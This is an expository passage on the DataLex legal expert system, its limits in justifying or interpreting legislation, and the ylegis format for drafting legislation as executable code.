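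DataLex can't justify the law to someone who thinks it is unreasonable, just as MYCIN couldn't justify its rules to a doctor who doubted them. The code contains what Parliament enacted, but the arguments for enacting it are in debates and reports. Users also have to interpret the law's words themselves. For example, they have to say whether someone has amended a complete specification, which requires knowing what counts as one.

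Anyone encoding an existing Act also has to interpret its structure, and may get it wrong. DataLex therefore has a second format, ylegis, in which people could draft new legislation so that the text Parliament passes is also the code that runs, with no separate translation to check. Mowbray and colleagues said in 2022 that experiments would be needed to find out how far drafters could take this approach.
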